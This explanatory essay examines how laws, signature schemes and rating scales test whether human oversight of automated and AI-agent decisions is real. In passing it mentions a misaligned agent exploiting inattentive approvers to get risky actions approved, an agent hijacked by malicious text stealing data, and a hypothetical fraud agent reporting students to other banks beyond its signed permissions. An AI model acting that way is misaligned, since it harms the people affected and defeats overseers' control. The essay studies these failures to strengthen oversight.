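In the Uber case, one company ran both the software and the review. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled on an arrangement split between companies, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. The company explained its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

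Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The score was plainly automated. On its effects, the judges relied on the German court's finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit.

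The judges worried that a rejected applicant might not get an explanation of the score from either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. Adding a loan officer at the bank would not solve this problem and would make it harder to notice.

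This test concerns effect, so a credit agency may already have made the decision even if a loan officer is present, well trained and free to approve the loan. Similarly, the company that supplies the bank's fraud software could be the one deciding to freeze accounts if it also operates the software and the bank's employees accept almost every alert.

The judgment sets no threshold for how strongly a bank must rely on a score, and the refusal rate for low scorers alone can mislead. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If it also refuses 93 of every 100 otherwise similar applicants with high scores, the bank is strict and the score makes little difference. If it refuses only 10 of every 100 high scorers, the score largely determines the outcome. An auditor therefore needs both rates, and preferably some cases in which the bank's staff decided before they saw the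 score.

### What newer rules require

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the design side. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must enable its overseers, as appropriate, to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
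- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Legislators have delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties will probably still not apply to the bank's fraud software, because the credit entry on the list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

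Article 14 is mostly about what overseers are able to do. A provider could show compliance by testing whether trained users can explain the system's limits, spot misleading output and stop the system within a set time. Such a test wouldn't show whether they do these things in routine work. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. An inspector can easily check that two people are named, but in the Uber case, which also involved two reviewers, the Amsterdam court wanted to know much more about them.

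Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's oversight duties are ill suited to AI agents, which carry out long sequences of actions and which people deploy to work with little human involvement. Many agents may also not count as high-risk, in which case Article 14 doesn't apply to them.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with provisions that have been in force since February 2026. Under these provisions, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act leaves the meaning of "meaningful" fairly open, but ministers may make regulations that specify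 cases in which involvement does or doesn't count.

Failing the test also has lighter consequences in Britain than in the EU. The British law generally permits automated decisions with significant effects, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British bank with a token reviewer would therefore have to provide these safeguards, but it usually wouldn't need to qualify for one of the EU's three exceptions.

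California's privacy regulator has written the most specific definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. The rules don't apply if a human involved in the decision knows how to interpret and use the technology's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

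A business could document all three with a short test for reviewers, a log of the files they opened and a check of their permissions in the software. But a reviewer who meets every condition may still accept the machine's output every time, and the rules don't take into account how often reviewers change it. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, which would probably have included a score like SCHUFA's. The regulator dropped that part, so a Californian lender can rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules if a qualified loan officer analyses each case.

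The measures in the last column below are inferences from each test. None of the rules prescribes them.

| Rule | What the test concerns | What could be measured |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, in the Uber ruling | The reviewer's competence and actual influence | Qualifications, alerts rejected, drivers heard, outcomes changed after a hearing |
| GDPR Article 22, in the SCHUFA ruling | The score's effect on the outcome | Refusal rates for similar people with high and low scores |
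| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer's understanding, authority and means to intervene | Results of user tests, time needed to stop the system |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether involvement is meaningful, given the extent of profiling | How much reviewers use beyond the profile, and how often it changes the result |
| California's rules | The reviewer's understanding, analysis and authority | Test scores, files opened, permission to change decisions |

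Having a person present is not enough to meet any of these tests. The SCHUFA test is the hardest to meet with paperwork alone, because the relevant evidence is the pattern of outcomes rather than a job description. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires data about many people, which a single refused applicant does not have.

### Letting employers decide whether they are covered

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to choose among candidates. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if its output serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

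The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly. It applies only when an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, and doesn't have to publish that conclusion or its reasons.

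The weight criterion is also a poor guide to influence. An employer might rank candidates by giving 60% weight to an interview mark and 40% to an AI score, both out of ten. The AI score has the lower weight, so the tool appears to fall outside the rules. But if interviewers dislike giving bad marks and give everyone a 7 or an 8, while the AI scores range from 1 to 10, the interview can change a candidate's total by at most 0.6 points and the AI score can change it by up to 3.6. The AI score would then largely determine the ranking, although the employer could truthfully say that human judgement carried more weight.

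For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The remaining employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that the law did not apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. An outsider cannot tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

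In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the New York City department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, but candidates who don't know that software scored their applications have little reason to complain.

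The New York law exempts employers whose recruiters exercise enough discretion, but it leaves employers to say how much discretion their recruiters exercise and doesn't really test the quality of their involvement. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring employers that claim an exemption to file a short statement of how they use the tool and a comparison of their shortlists with and without the AI score.

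### Whether to repair oversight rules or replace them

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies, including Article 22 and a draft of the AI Act. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Ben Green argues that all three approaches have a more basic problem than loose definitions, because they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. Officials are prone to automation bias, and when they depart from an algorithm's advice they often make the outcome worse.

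If that is right, an oversight rule can do harm. An agency may hesitate to adopt an algorithm that makes serious mistakes, but requiring an official to check every result makes the algorithm look acceptable, even though the official will miss many of the mistakes. When a missed mistake causes a scandal, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. In Green's view, oversight policies legitimise flawed systems that governments should not be using.

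Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's argument and evidence, and could reject the proposal. An agency that planned to have a caseworker check every decision would have to test those checks before deployment. If caseworkers missed most of the errors planted in a trial, the agency could not count their review as a safeguard.

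The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) share much of this diagnosis in *Humans in the Loop*. They warn against assuming that people and machines will each contribute what they do best, because a badly designed combination can produce human slowness and bias together with machine inflexibility. But, like Davidovic, they would settle the purpose of oversight first, and they want lawmakers to fix the rules by stating what the human is there to do. For example, a human may be there to correct errors, to justify a decision to the person affected or to slow the process down. They argue that each role needs different skills and working conditions, and that the law should regulate the person and machine as a single system, as it has long done for railways and nuclear power stations.

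This answers part of Green's argument well. Evidence that officials are poor at catching errors does not show that they are poor at listening to a claimant or explaining a refusal. It is a weaker answer for agencies that defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, because they rely on that official to catch errors, the role for which Green's evidence is most damaging.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Both definitions require more than a reviewer with authority. Its example of failed oversight is the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.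 Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Formal power to override a system may not be enough either. The EDPS observes that operators hesitate to use it because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. It recommends that systems give confidence scores and reasons for their outputs, recognise cases they can't handle and pass those cases to a person. More radically, it proposes a presumption of automation wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, so that the organisation would treat the system as if it operated autonomously and apply effective oversight to it.

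The EDPS says that it is not interpreting the law, so the presumption is advice. If the presumption were a legal rule, it would remove much of the incentive that Article 22 creates to hire somebody just to click "approve", because a bank would have to show that its reviewers reach their own decisions before it could claim that humans were deciding. Green would probably still object that the bank could run the software in the meantime.

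Courts can force companies to produce this kind of evidence, but slowly. One of the Uber drivers received an email about the fraud allegation in August 2020, and the appeal court found the human review inadequate two years and eight months later. The drivers needed a union and a campaign group to get that far.

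## What a recorded approval proves

Two Uber employees had to agree to each deactivation, but the Amsterdam appeal court couldn't tell what they had contributed. Developers of AI agents are now designing stronger records of approval, often with digital signatures. A signature can be excellent evidence that someone used a particular key, but people tend to infer much more from it.

To sign a file digitally, a device computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns liability for AI agents, cites the American signature standard, under which signatures show where data came from and support *non-repudiation*, meaning that the signer can't credibly deny having signed.

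A signed approval might be offered as proof of six different claims. The last column suggests where the missing evidence could come from.

| Claim | Does a valid signature establish it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This key was used | Yes | Not needed |
| This person was present | Only if nobody else can use the key | A fingerprint or face check at the moment of signing |
| This person saw the relevant facts | No, it shows only which file the key signed | A record of what the screen showed and which documents the person opened |
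| This person understood the effect | No | The person's own forecast of the effect, written before signing |
| This person could have refused | No | The person's permissions, and earlier refusals that managers respected |
| This person wrote the decision | No | Dated drafts and edits |

Some systems cannot prove even the first claim to an outsider. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a fast method in which the user and the operator's gateway hold the same secret key. The operator can use the key to check that a message is authentic, but could also use it to forge one, so the record proves little to a judge who doesn't trust the operator. The bank's approval log may be weaker still if a click only adds a row to a database that the bank's administrators can edit.

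The key may also belong to someone other than the person named. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol for tracing an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. In its first version, every signature uses the key of the organisation that issues the record. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases by AI agents, similarly allows the agent provider's key to be used to sign for the user (*Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*). In such cases, a valid signature shows that an organisation vouches for the person's approval. How strongly it supports the claim that the person approved depends on how well the organisation checked who gave the approval.

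AP2 does more to show people what they are signing. Before anyone signs, a "trusted surface" must display the purchase and obtain consent, and it must run on predictable code, with no language model. This makes it harder for an agent to describe one purchase and collect a signature for another. The documentation says the verified records can then serve as evidence of what the user saw, but strictly they are evidence of what the software was supposed to display, since a person can sign without reading.

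Even a careful approver may get too little information. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) gives the example of an analysis that finds, with moderate confidence, that option A is best if demand stays high and a certain supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summary, the executive reads that the analysis "identifies Option A as optimal". Each person may have summarised reasonably, but the conditions have disappeared. Hill calls this a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds that a sound decision needs and those the approver can still see and question. Measuring review time would not reveal the gap, because the executive may have studied the summary for an hour. An auditor could list the conditions in the original analysis and count how many reached the approver. Hill has not yet tested this theory.

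### Holding the key and meaning the result

In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation. *Key-holder non-repudiation* proves that the holder of a private key produced a signature, and engineers can achieve it reliably. *Intent non-repudiation* would also prove that a person understood and intended a specific effect. Nobody knows how to achieve this for agents, because a model works out the steps between the approval and the effect, and its reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

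Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography can't close the gap. They think it can be narrowed if a person approves consequential actions again when they come up, or if engineers prove formally that an action must fall within the original instruction. Such a proof is difficult when the instruction is an ordinary English sentence.

A program can predict whether a purchase will stay under budget and check afterwards whether it did. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that whether the purchase was what the user wanted has no such definite answer, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. A user who doesn't complain may just be putting up with the result. Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a pass or fail on the rules and to give, separately, an openly uncertain estimate of whether the action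 matches the user's intent.

For this reason Bhatia and Neuman object to the name Verifiable Intent, a standard that Mastercard developed with Google. Fourez (2026) introduced it for Mastercard in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, asking how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body now developing both payment standards, writes that it gives verifiable evidence of "what the user actually approved". Bhatia and Neuman accept the cryptography, which ties a purchase to limits on amount, merchant and time, but they worry that auditors and regulators will take the name to mean that the harder problem is solved.

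They are right about the name, but probably too pessimistic about evidence of intent. Courts routinely infer what people intended from what they wrote, what they knew and how they reacted. An approver who writes down the expected result before signing leaves much better evidence than one who only clicks to approve. The note provides this evidence, and the signature only protects it from later changes.

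### Forty steps under one signature

Suppose a manager at the bank signs an instruction to an AI agent: find the fraud ring that is using our new student accounts, and stop it. The signed file permits the agent to read account records and freeze up to 50 accounts before midnight. The agent then takes forty steps:

- In steps 1 to 28, it reads account records.
- At step 29, it settles on a rule that accounts belong to the ring if they share an address and have received money from the same sender.
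- In steps 30 to 39, it freezes the ten accounts that fit the rule.
- At step 40, it reports the ten customers to a fraud database that other banks consult.

The ten customers turn out to be students who live in the same hall of residence and receive grants from the same university.

From one log, the bank could say that a human approved 0%, 97.5% or 100% of the agent's forty steps, depending on how it counts approval. If it counts only steps the manager literally signed, the total is zero, because the manager signed the file before the agent had done anything. If it counts steps that stayed within the permissions, the total is 39, because the file doesn't mention reports to other banks. If it counts every step the agent took in response to the signed instruction, the total is forty.

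The agent caused the damage at step 29, when it decided who counted as a fraudster. That decision broke no rule, and the ten freezes that followed were well under the limit of 50. A program that checks permissions would flag step 40 but allow the freezes.

Dalugoda's protocol would preserve the manager's authorisation well. The manager's instruction and limits go into a signed record, and each agent that receives part of the task adds an entry. Each new signature covers all the earlier entries, so later alterations can be detected. But Dalugoda leaves other software to check whether actions fit the instruction. The protocol records handovers between agents, so forty steps by a single agent might appear as one entry with a short summary, and the protocol can't detect whether that summary is misleading.

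*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a fuller record, called agent non-repudiation. Someone first specifies which kinds of action the system must account for. For each such action, the log ties together the agent that acted, its inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence, so that not even the operator can change an entry unnoticed. If the bank had included the choice of a rule among those actions, it could prove what happened at step 29, but it still couldn't prove that the manager wanted the rule.

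Most companies seem far from having either kind of record. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. *AI Identity* (2026) lists verifying intent among five problems that no current technology solves. For example, an agent hijacked by malicious text can steal from a database even when a valid mathematical proof shows that it had permission to open it.

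AP2 uses two signatures to record who signed what. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "open mandate" containing conditions, such as two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. When the agent finds tickets, it uses its own key to sign a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The merchant receives both and checks the closed mandate against the open one. The record then accurately shows that the user set the conditions and the agent chose the seats. A program can easily check the price, but it can't check "near the main stage" until someone specifies which rows count.

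AP2 also requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy before the user signs, and lets an unsure merchant bring the user back to confirm. The bank could similarly require a second approval after step 29, with the rule and the ten names on the screen. The manager might then have recognised the hall of residence. A single approval at that point would probably have helped more than a separate click for each of the forty steps.

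### Approving and writing

When a model drafts a text and a person makes only small corrections, the person's signature should be read as meaning that they reviewed the text and released it. In *ClawXiv*, a proposed archive for research that people write together with AI, Kornai (2026) argues that such a signature does not mean the person wrote the text, although people often take it that way.

Kornai proposes storing the text in layers. Layer 0 is the AI's draft, with the name of the model, the time and an identifier for the conversation, and nobody may change it. Each later layer contains only one person's edits. For layer *n*, that person signs a fingerprint of layer *n* − 1, the edits and the time. Signing layer 2 does not endorse the changes in layer 3. The author who releases the text adds an envelope signature over the whole stack to approve its current state and vouch for its history.

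In the bank's case, layer 0 would be the software's recommendation, layer 1 would be the employee's changes, and the envelope would be the decision to freeze the account. This would be clearly better than recording a single click, because the bank could no longer present an unedited recommendation as an employee's work.

An empty layer 1 would still be ambiguous, since the employee may have checked everything and found nothing to change. Layers can also understate a person's contribution. A researcher who spends an afternoon steering a model towards an argument and then signs the draft unchanged has contributed a lot but has no edits to show. Light rewording, by contrast, looks like authorship in a list of changes. Kornai suggests adding a note to the record in such cases and concedes that signing can't replace good faith. The commands for layered signing are still only planned.

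In a passage it credits to an AI co-author, Claude Sonnet 4.6, *ClawXiv* adds that a signature works only if the signer and the reader agree on what it means. At the bank, an employee may click "approve" to mean "I have seen this", while an auditor takes it as "I have checked this and agree". The bank could remove much of the confusion by printing the intended meaning beside the button.

### Where the human enters the computation

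An approval usually comes after the machine has done its work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this limits the approver by using the oracle machine, an abstract computer from the theory of computation. An oracle machine can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In the paper's model, the person is the outside source. A question to the person counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and stopping the machine does not count as an output.

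They distinguish three designs. Let *x* be the case, *m* the machine's computation and *h* the person's answer:

- **Trivial monitoring:** the output is *m*(*x*) or nothing. The person can only let the process finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** the output is *h*(*m*(*x*)). The machine asks one real question and returns the answer as the result.
- **Involved interaction:** the machine asks a question, uses the answer to work out the next one and carries on, with no limit fixed in advance.

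Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it proposes one route and the driver takes or ignores it. In endpoint action, it offers the fastest route, the most economical and a few others, and the driver picks. In involved interaction, the driver says "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks about dates, luggage and company, and may then recommend the train.

A sign-off that offers only "approve" or "stop" is trivial monitoring, no matter how senior the signer is. The signer has no influence on which options the machine considered or how it compared them. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction, where the stakes are high.

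This is good advice for complex decisions, but the label "trivial" can mislead. Whether the employee stops a freeze matters a great deal to the bank's customer. The classification also depends on how someone describes the process, even when the employee's power is the same. If a rejection simply halts the software, the bank has trivial monitoring. If a rejection makes the software record "account stays open" as its result, the same click has two possible outputs and counts as an endpoint action.

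*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies designs by whether the process can produce a decision without the person. Someone is in the loop (a gate) if it cannot, even when their approval is routine, and on the loop (a switch) if it can. The bank's employee is in the loop under this scheme and a trivial monitor under the other. The two labels are compatible, because someone can be necessary for a decision without having shaped it.

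The number of questions a machine asks a person doesn't show how much influence that person had. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a machine could ask someone to add one and one, which it could do itself, or ask for a real judgement and then ignore the answer. The form of the questions also affects whether a person can realistically answer them. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but a person who can answer the list couldn't compare that many options.

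When a person and a machine have shaped each other's contributions over many rounds, it may be impossible to work out who caused a mistake, even with a full log. Responsibility is much easier to assign when the person makes a single decision at the end. Chiodo and colleagues argue informally, but do not prove, that this trade-off between human involvement and clear responsibility is unavoidable. The clearest sign-off may therefore come from someone who contributed very little.

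### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person who signs off on a decision can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the companies behind it.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a death in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian crossing the road. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified them for most of that time, and warned the employee with 0.2 seconds left, which is roughly a human reaction time. Only the employee was held criminally liable, although investigators had also criticised Uber's safety culture.

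The employee was partly to blame, having looked down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. But blame is different from *causal responsibility*, which is a person's actual contribution to an outcome. The employee's contribution was one of several. The software also couldn't recognise a jaywalker, and the job required someone to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

A recorded approval can make this kind of blame easier to assign. Investigators have to reconstruct who did what after a crash, but after a wrongful freeze the bank already has an employee's name and the time of the click. The same log may contain nothing about the vendor who set the threshold or the manager who allowed 20 seconds per case.

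Defenders of sign-off can reply that a signature is useful because it names someone who must answer for the decision, even if it doesn't prove what anyone intended. According to *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a human in the loop gives people confidence that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to prevent it. *How to Count AIs* would similarly assign responsibility based on who holds a key and who delegated to whom, which avoids difficult questions about the identity of an AI agent.

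The incentive works only if the signer can prevent the mistakes. Punishing an employee who has no power to reject a freeze won't prevent the next wrongful one. Someone can also be held responsible without an individual's signature. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discounted fare. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument.

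Li and colleagues call for a final human signature where the governing rules require an answerable person, as in medical sign-off, court decisions and the release of safety-critical engineering. They say that designating a signer is not enough unless that person has adequate evidence, enough time and the power to override or abort. Hill adds that others must be able to inspect the reasons for the decision, and that a body must be entitled to demand an explanation. Hill also wants each person to be answerable in proportion to their influence and control.

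Hill suggests that if an organisation can't adequately show the approver the grounds for a decision, making the decision smaller or easier to reverse may be better than adding documents. The bank could, for instance, let an employee with little information hold a suspicious transfer for a day but not freeze the whole account.

Chiodo and colleagues oppose making the human solely liable, unless that person was malicious or seriously negligent. They cite British cases about workers who were exposed to asbestos by several employers and developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords divided liability by exposure. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure owed 30% of the damages. Parliament soon replaced this rule for mesothelioma, but courts could adapt the method to AI and divide the damages for a wrongful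 freeze among the vendor, the bank and the employee according to how much each had raised the risk. Courts would need evidence of what each had done, and a log containing only the final approver's name would provide little of that evidence.

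## Rating scales for human agency and what people report

Approval logs contain little information about how much a person contributed to a decision. Some researchers therefore have workers, experts or language models rate human involvement directly on a scale. Others ask people how much control they felt they had. These ratings are human-agency metrics, and they don't require anyone to approve a decision.

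### How much involvement a task needs

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, introduced the Human Agency Scale in a survey of American workers. Its five levels describe how much an AI agent depends on a person:

- **H1:** the agent does the whole task alone.
- **H2:** the agent performs best with a little human input.
- **H3:** the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
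- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- **H5:** the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

A higher level is not meant to be better, since different tasks suit different levels.

Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same 844 tasks, with at least two experts rating each one. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose a higher level, meaning more human involvement, for 47.5% and a lower level for the remaining quarter. The experts rated tasks mostly at H1 in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. Workers most often chose H3, which was the most common level in 47 occupations. Only editors mostly chose H5.

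Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers their desired level, but the survey asked how much collaboration with an AI system "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An editor who would happily hand over the work but thinks that AI edits badly should answer 5. A separate question asked how much workers would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do all of it. On 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer to that question was on the favourable side of the scale.

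The workers' higher levels may therefore reflect a lower opinion of AI as much as a wish to stay in charge. The recorded interviews partly support this. About 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work, and their most common concern was that it isn't accurate or reliable enough. The experts didn't fully agree with each other on the levels either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

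Neither group rated how much control anyone actually had. Suppose experts rate the bank's review of suspicious accounts H4 because the software makes too many mistakes alone. That rating means the bank needs people to do real work on the files, and it stays the same even if an employee clears the queue one day without opening a file. If the software improves, the task may drop to H2 even though the employee's authority hasn't changed.

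### From a survey question to a label for conversations

Some of the same researchers later used the scale to describe what people did. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations with Claude.ai, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation and reports results only for groups of similar conversations.

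The model put 72% of the conversations at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2, leaving at most about 10% for H3 and H5 together. The share at H1 or H2 was 58.7% for making presentations but 4.9% for personal medical guidance. Shao and colleagues conclude that human-led collaboration dominates.

That conclusion depends heavily on what H4 means. The instructions to the model label H4 "human leads, AI assists" but keep the survey's definition, that the AI requires human input to complete the task. The bank's employee is needed for every freeze but doesn't lead any of them. A model that followed the H4 definition could classify this employee as leading the work. If it gave more weight to the "minimal human input" of H2, it could classify the same process as nearly autonomous.

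People can also direct work without being needed. For example, a user might spend an hour guiding a model through a letter that it could have written equally well alone. The instructions refer to "the level of human agency and control", which concerns what happened in the conversation, but the answer options describe what the AI needs. The model doing the rating has to choose which of these to judge.

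In one published example of H4, a user pastes in a long text telling the model to drop its usual rules, then asks for a complete step-by-step guide to finding their authentic self. The researchers explain the label by saying the user supplied extensive material and repeatedly controlled the direction. That description is fair, but the user left the guide's content to the model.

To check the labels from the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers hand-labelled only ten conversations per question from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The model's labels initially matched theirs in 56% of cases. The researchers then revised the instructions until the match on those conversations reached 100%. Because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations, the final figure doesn't measure how well the labels fit any others. Even ten correct labels on ten new conversations would be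 compatible with an error rate of about 25%. The researchers also found no clean example of H5 to publish. They acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels against the Claude conversations themselves, and expect some to be wrong.

Other results from the study complicate the picture of people in charge. In 41% of the conversations, users got the lowest score for breaking up the work because they asked for the entire output at once. Shao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people mostly think in terms of delegating to the AI rather than managing it step by step. People can delegate and still lead, as a client does when sending back an architect's drawings, but the 72% figure alone gives readers little reason to expect delegation.

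The labels for how people treated the output are probably a better guide, because they describe what people visibly did. Users accepted the output unchanged in 21% of the lowest-stakes conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones. The share who substantially reworked it rose to 60% at the second-highest level of stakes, then fell to 52% at the highest. The researchers worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. Even these labels don't cover what happens after the chat, when a user might take a draft contract to a lawyer or sign it unread.

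The sample is also skewed towards human involvement. It comes from a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types, and excludes products such as Claude Code, in which an agent may work alone for long periods. The 72% therefore shouldn't be applied to AI agents.

The scale would be more useful if researchers rated how much human involvement a task needs separately from what people actually do. If experts rated a task H4 but records showed people accepting the output unread, the gap would suggest that oversight was missing. Ratings of what people do would need their own definitions, based on acts such as setting a constraint or rejecting a draft.

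### The role a designer gives the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, rates an agent's design instead of the task. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The developer can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

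The essay describes five roles for the user and numbers them in the opposite direction to the Human Agency Scale, with the most human control at level 1. The bank examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level and role | What the user can do | What this could mean at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, with help on request | An employee investigates an account and asks the agent to summarise its transactions |
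| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, edits the agent's output and can take over | The employee and the agent divide the suspicious accounts between them |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over directly | The employee tells the agent which patterns deserve a closer look |
| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The employee confirms the freezes that the agent proposes |
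| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The employee sees which accounts the agent has frozen |

These roles describe control more directly than the Human Agency Scale does, because they specify the user's powers. An auditor can test whether an employee can edit the agent's plan or take over its work. But a role describes only what the design allows the user to do, and a collaborator who accepts everything has no more influence than a careless approver. The essay leaves open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting their inattention to get risky actions approved.

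The difference between neighbouring levels can also be small in practice. In the essay's example, one agent can earn money entirely alone and another needs a simple approval first. If the user readily approves, the two agents pose similar risks.

A low level doesn't guarantee that a human is involved, because the essay allows the "user" to be another AI agent. If a second agent directed the bank's fraud agent at every step, the fraud agent would be at level 1 even if no employee took part. A low level is therefore evidence of human control only if the user is known to be a person.

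The essay proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. Evaluators first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more involved help until the agent succeeds. The agent's level depends on the least involvement it needed to succeed.

This procedure has the same problem as the labels for conversations, because it measures how much help the agent needs. Suppose an agent can finish every task alone but lets its user edit the plan or take over at any time. It would pass the first round and count as level 5, where the user should have only an off-switch. Two agents with identical controls could also get different levels because one was better at the tasks, which contradicts the essay's separation of autonomy from ability. A more direct test would be to try each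 control and record whether the agent obeys.

### Whether a model's replies support the user

An assistant can also strengthen or weaken its user's agency through what it writes. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future by acting, and score AI models on six behaviours that they think support it. These were the average scores of 25 models:

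| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

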